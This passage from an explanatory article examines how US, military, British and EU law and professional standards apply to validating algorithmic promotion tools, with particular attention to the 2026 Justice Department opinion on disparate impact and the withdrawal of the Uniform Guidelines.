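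The opinion's most concrete complaint is about the paperwork the Uniform Guidelines require. The lawyers counted 34 items that the Guidelines call "essential" in documenting a criterion validity study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. A study that omits one without good reason is incomplete. The items include a full description of every criterion, the averages and spread of all scores, and any statistical corrections for unreliable ratings or range restriction. Employers rely on secondary guides to understand the requirements, including one that is 192 pages long.

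That is a lot of record-keeping for a town that gives a short written test to eight candidates. But an analyst who ran the sealed study would already have most of those items, because nobody can interpret a correlation of 0.36 without knowing which corrections produced it. There is also more reason to keep detailed records on a model that scores thousands of people by rules no official can read than there was for the pencil-and-paper tests of 1978.

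The Office of Legal Counsel then proposed three limits on liability. Applied to the caseworker's suit, they would change the result at every step.

| Step | Usual reading | Justice Department's reading |
|---|---|---|
| She shows that the practice causes the gap | She identifies the tool's cut-off and presents the statistics | She must also show that the tool itself, and not outside factors or another practice, caused the gap |
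| The agency justifies the practice | It proves the tool is job related and consistent with business necessity | It is enough that the tool rationally serves a valid purpose, and selection procedures are presumed job related |
| She offers an alternative | She shows another practice would serve the agency with less impact | The alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and the agency wins if that is debatable |

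Under the standard in the middle row, a tool that reads job evaluations would almost certainly pass even if its scores had no correlation with performance as a team leader, because reading evaluations is a plausible way to choose people. The caseload exercise would probably fail as an alternative because it needs assessors for 400 candidates, even though it improves the predictions.

### Replies to the opinion

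On July 1 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argued that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its original text also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They objected that the department relied heavily on Justice Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and had produced no evidence that current law pushes employers into race-based decisions.

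The presumption of job-relatedness is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The procedures the department would presume to be job related include aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, both of which the Court struck down in that case. The Office of Legal Counsel responded by treating *Griggs* as a case of likely intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court held that intent didn't matter.

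The history of the 1991 law is also a problem for the department. *Wards Cove* (1989) made disparate-impact cases much harder to win. Congress responded with the 1991 law, whose stated purposes include codifying "business necessity" as used in *Griggs* and other Supreme Court decisions before *Wards Cove*. For alternative practices, the statute adopts the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. The department nevertheless cites *Wards Cove* in requiring an alternative to be equally effective, taking cost into account. That requirement has some earlier support, because the department can also cite O'Connor's opinion in *Watson* (1988).

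Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, replied that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects workers of every race equally. Her example is a trucking company that rejected women as drivers, many of whom had already done the work, because of a test it had no evidence was related to the job. The company settled with the EEOC in 2021. The case concerned hiring, but an untested promotion score could likewise exclude a caseworker who has led a team for a year.

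Burrows also argued that disparate-impact law is one of the few legal incentives to check that automated employment tools work as advertised. The incentive is only partial, because a tool that predicts nothing but selects every group at about the same rate gives nobody a disparate-impact claim, and the law leaves an employer free to keep using it.

The courts' response is uncertain. In *Ricci* the Supreme Court expressly declined to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with the Constitution. In 2015 it allowed disparate-impact claims under housing law but warned that they needed limits. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Justice Department would apply the same approach to employment. Burrows thinks the comparison fails because *Callais* concerned an electoral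 district deliberately drawn by race. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), lawyers and scholars see the Justice Department's opinion as groundwork for asking the Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

### From the opinion to the regulations

A Justice Department opinion doesn't repeal any regulation, so each agency has to change its own. The EEOC began with affirmative action, voting on June 30 to withdraw 1979 guidance on voluntary plans.

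OPM followed with an interim rule that removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its personnel regulations. The rule took effect on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. An interim rule takes effect before the agency collects comments, in this case for 60 days. OPM kept its older requirements that agencies base a selection procedure on a study of the job, have professionals develop it, and use it without unlawful discrimination. Those requirements apply to competitive civil service promotions as well as hiring.

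A federal agency must still study the team leader's job and connect its tool to that work, but the regulation no longer cites a document that explains how. The agency could decide that a developer's assurance is enough, or it could keep using the 1978 methods, which the rule does not forbid.

The EEOC's own copy of the Guidelines will take longer to remove because the agency plans to handle it in two parts. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the agency planned to issue a final rule in November withdrawing the interpretive part, which explains how to validate a procedure. The rule would take effect in January 2027. For the recordkeeping part, the agency planned a proposal open to public comment. Seyfarth, a law firm, reported that Lucas told a fellow commissioner, Kotagal, that the agency expected to address the Guidelines in a future proposal.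 Kotagal had defended collecting data on the make-up of workforces, partly because validation studies and disparate-impact analyses need it.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October the agency had sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, the last stage before publication. No final rule had been reported by early December 2026, so the Guidelines still seem to be in force at the EEOC. On October 28 the agency withdrew related guidance from 2012 on criminal records, effective immediately, but noted that employers need not drop lawful practices they had adopted in response.

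Even a final rule would not eliminate the Guidelines entirely. The EEOC's notice says its action doesn't affect how other agencies apply them, and the rules for government contractors contained a full copy in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

### What an employer can still lose

Withdrawing the Guidelines also hurts employers, because courts had long treated a study that met them as an accepted way to prove business necessity. The National Law Review article points out that employers must still prove it but no longer have an official method for doing so. Judges may keep using the 1978 principles because they reflect established science, but this is uncertain.

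Private lawsuits don't depend on the government's priorities, and they don't have to come soon after an agency buys its software. In *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010), a case about fire department applicants, the Supreme Court held that each use of a test's results can give rise to a new disparate-impact claim. An agency that adopts a tool in 2026 and is still using it in 2030 could face a suit under a different administration. One compliance lawyer told Bloomberg Government that many actions employers take now are unlikely to reach court before President Trump's term ends. Labor economists told the same reporter that fewer new clients had asked them for company-wide bias audits in recent years, so some employers may lack records when they are sued.

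Federal civilian employees can sue for discrimination over a promotion only under Title VII, and they must complain to their own agency before going to court. They can also ask for a hearing before an EEOC administrative judge. Class complaints matter here because a claim about selection rates concerns a whole group. The American Federation of Government Employees has sued the EEOC, accusing it of telling its judges to pause federal employees' class actions. According to Law360's *Union Says EEOC Can't Dodge Claims Of Class Action Freeze*, several cases have since resumed, but the union argues that this doesn't settle the matter.

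State law also protects state and city employees. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in promotion and other job decisions in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and has required them to tell employees when they use it. California's rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, cover promotion and require employers to keep the related data for four years. New York City requires published bias audits of some tools. State discrimination law can also apply to vendors. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California pushed back when Workday, which sells personnel software, argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply to a suit over its AI hiring tools.

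Age claims are also outside the dispute. The Supreme Court held in 2005, in a case about police officers' pay in Jackson, Mississippi, that the age discrimination law allows disparate-impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel said it was not addressing that law. An employer can defend an age claim by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity. A promotion model that lowers scores for long service in one grade could still lead to an age claim.

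### Uniformed promotion boards

Title VII covers civilian employees of the military departments, but federal courts have consistently held that it doesn't cover uniformed members, so a sergeant can't bring a disparate-impact claim under it. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does apply to soldiers, and it forbids intentional discrimination. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a verbal test for police recruits in the District of Columbia, the Supreme Court held that unequal results alone don't violate that guarantee. An Army algorithm that passed over one group more often than another, without anyone intending it, would therefore probably be lawful even if nobody had ever checked that it predicted performance.

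Equal protection limits attempts to correct such a gap. In 2002 a federal appeals court reviewed Air Force instructions that told a board to treat women and minority officers differently when choosing whom to dismiss. The court held that the instructions classified officers by race and gender, so the government had to justify them under demanding standards. A model with a built-in penalty for group differences could raise the same question.

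Military officer promotions have their own statute, which is stricter about procedure than Title VII. Every member of an officer promotion board signs a report certifying that the board carefully considered each officer's record. A majority of the members must also find each officer they recommend fully qualified. Members would find it hard to sign the report if software had removed half the files before anyone read them. This is probably why Army officials said they would need new authority from Congress to use AI for officers as they do for sergeants, whose boards mainly follow the services' own regulations. The command screening algorithm could go ahead in 2023 because it determines who is invited to an assessment, not who is promoted.

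An officer passed over for promotion can ask for a special board if the first board acted contrary to law or lacked important information. The officer would have a good argument for one if board members had read only an AI summary that left out the officer's combat command. The statute protects a fair reading of the file, but it has no test of whether the people selected go on to perform well.

### The White House memo on high-impact AI

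M-25-21, an April 2025 memo to federal agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget, is the rule that comes closest to requiring a test of the software itself. Under the memo, AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The 2024 memo it replaced listed pay and promotion among the uses presumed to affect people's rights.

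M-25-21 lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, but the definition determines whether a use is high-impact, so an agency can show that a listed use falls outside it, and an unlisted use can fall within it. A score that determines which 74 files a board reads is clearly a principal basis for the decision about the 326 people whose files it doesn't read, and losing a promotion is a material loss. A tool might fall outside the definition if the board sees its scores only after voting.

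Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for high-impact uses. They must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements in particular cases if they record a reason. The memo doesn't define what a promotion tool should predict, so an agency could pass its own test by showing that the software's recommendations match past promotion boards' decisions.

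The memo exempts national security systems. Their legal definition includes systems critical to military missions but excludes routine administrative software, such as personnel management software. So the memo probably covers the Army's promotion software, unless that software runs on a classified system or falls under another part of the definition. If the memo does cover it, the memo requires more of a sergeants' promotion algorithm than discrimination law does.

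| Rule | Federal civilian agency | Uniformed armed forces | State or city government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII disparate-impact claims | Yes | No | Yes |
| OPM rule requiring a job analysis | Yes, for the competitive service | No | No |
| White House memo M-25-21 | Yes, if high-impact | Probably, if high-impact | No |
| State discrimination law | No | No | Yes |
| Constitutional ban on intentional discrimination | Yes | Yes | Yes |

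### A British promotion test that nobody could explain

British law covers similar claims by a different route. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing, required civil servants to pass a test called the Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. A 2010 report for the ministry found that, for unknown reasons, ethnic minority candidates passed at 40.3 percent of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4 percent of the rate of younger ones.

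In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court rejected the ministry's argument that the candidates who sued had to show why their group did worse on the test. Lower courts had disagreed on this point. The candidates had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered the same disadvantage. The employer could answer that a particular person failed for some other reason, such as not preparing or not finishing the paper. It could also justify the test as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

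That ruling matters for machine learning because developers often can't say why a model scores one group lower, and under *Essop* not knowing the reason doesn't help the employer. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, also noted that the cause of a disadvantage need not be unlawful or under the employer's control. By contrast, the Justice Department's reading of American law would protect an employer from liability for a gap caused by outside factors.

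Hale said there was no shame in having to justify a practice, and that a wise employer would monitor the effects of its policies and try to reduce unequal effects. A justification still needs evidence, so a British agency would want much the same validation study as an American one. British law also goes further than American law for the armed forces, since service members can bring discrimination claims to an employment tribunal once they have made an internal service complaint.

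### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates promotion software as well as promotion decisions. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that employers use to make promotion decisions as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and declare how accurate it is. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, and public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

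These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for employment systems. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the high-risk systems they already use comply.

The Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate but doesn't specify what a promotion score should predict. A developer could declare 94 percent agreement with past boards and supply every required document without ever measuring performance in the higher job, a mistake that Army-style tools make easy. The duty to use relevant data gives a regulator some basis for objecting, though no regulator has yet had to apply it to a promotion tool.

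The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. An army could argue that this exclusion covers a promotion model built for its own soldiers, but it would not cover a model that a government used for its whole civil service. Separate EU directives on equal treatment already ban unjustified indirect discrimination in promotion in both public and private employment.

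### Professional standards

Work psychologists have their own professional standards, which governments cannot withdraw. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology publishes *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, most recently revised in 2018. Three American education and psychology organizations jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014. Both treat validity as a single question of whether the evidence supports using a score for a particular purpose. Criterion, content and construct evidence can all help answer that question, whereas the Uniform Guidelines treated them more like separate ways to establish validity.

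Some critics of the Guidelines strongly support validation. McDaniel, Kepes and Banks argued in 2011 that the Guidelines harmed personnel selection because they had not kept up with the science, including research that lets employers use evidence from similar jobs elsewhere. The modern standards serve a small agency that pools its results with others, or borrows a larger agency's study, better than the 1978 text does. The psychologists and the Justice Department partly agree on this, though the department would lower the requirement for evidence and the psychologists would update it.

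In 2023 the society recommended that scores from assessments that use AI predict later job performance or another relevant outcome, relate clearly to the job, stay consistent when the same person is assessed again, and be fair. It also recommended that developers document their decisions well enough for someone else to audit them. A model that developers have checked only against past boards does not meet the first recommendation.

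Professional standards for employee selection are not law, but expert witnesses bring them into court. In 2024 the Supreme Court told federal judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Judges deciding whether a selection tool is job related therefore have less reason to rely on the EEOC, but as much reason as before to hear from psychologists. If the Uniform Guidelines are rescinded, a public employer's lawyers will probably argue from the professional standards instead.

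Public agencies also have reasons besides lawsuits to validate their tools. The merit principles in US civil service law call for promotion based on relative ability, knowledge and skills, and an agency that has never compared its tool's scores with later performance can't know whether it is following those principles. Validation evidence also takes years to collect, so an agency that waits until a trial is near, as the paper mill in *Albemarle* did, will probably start too late.
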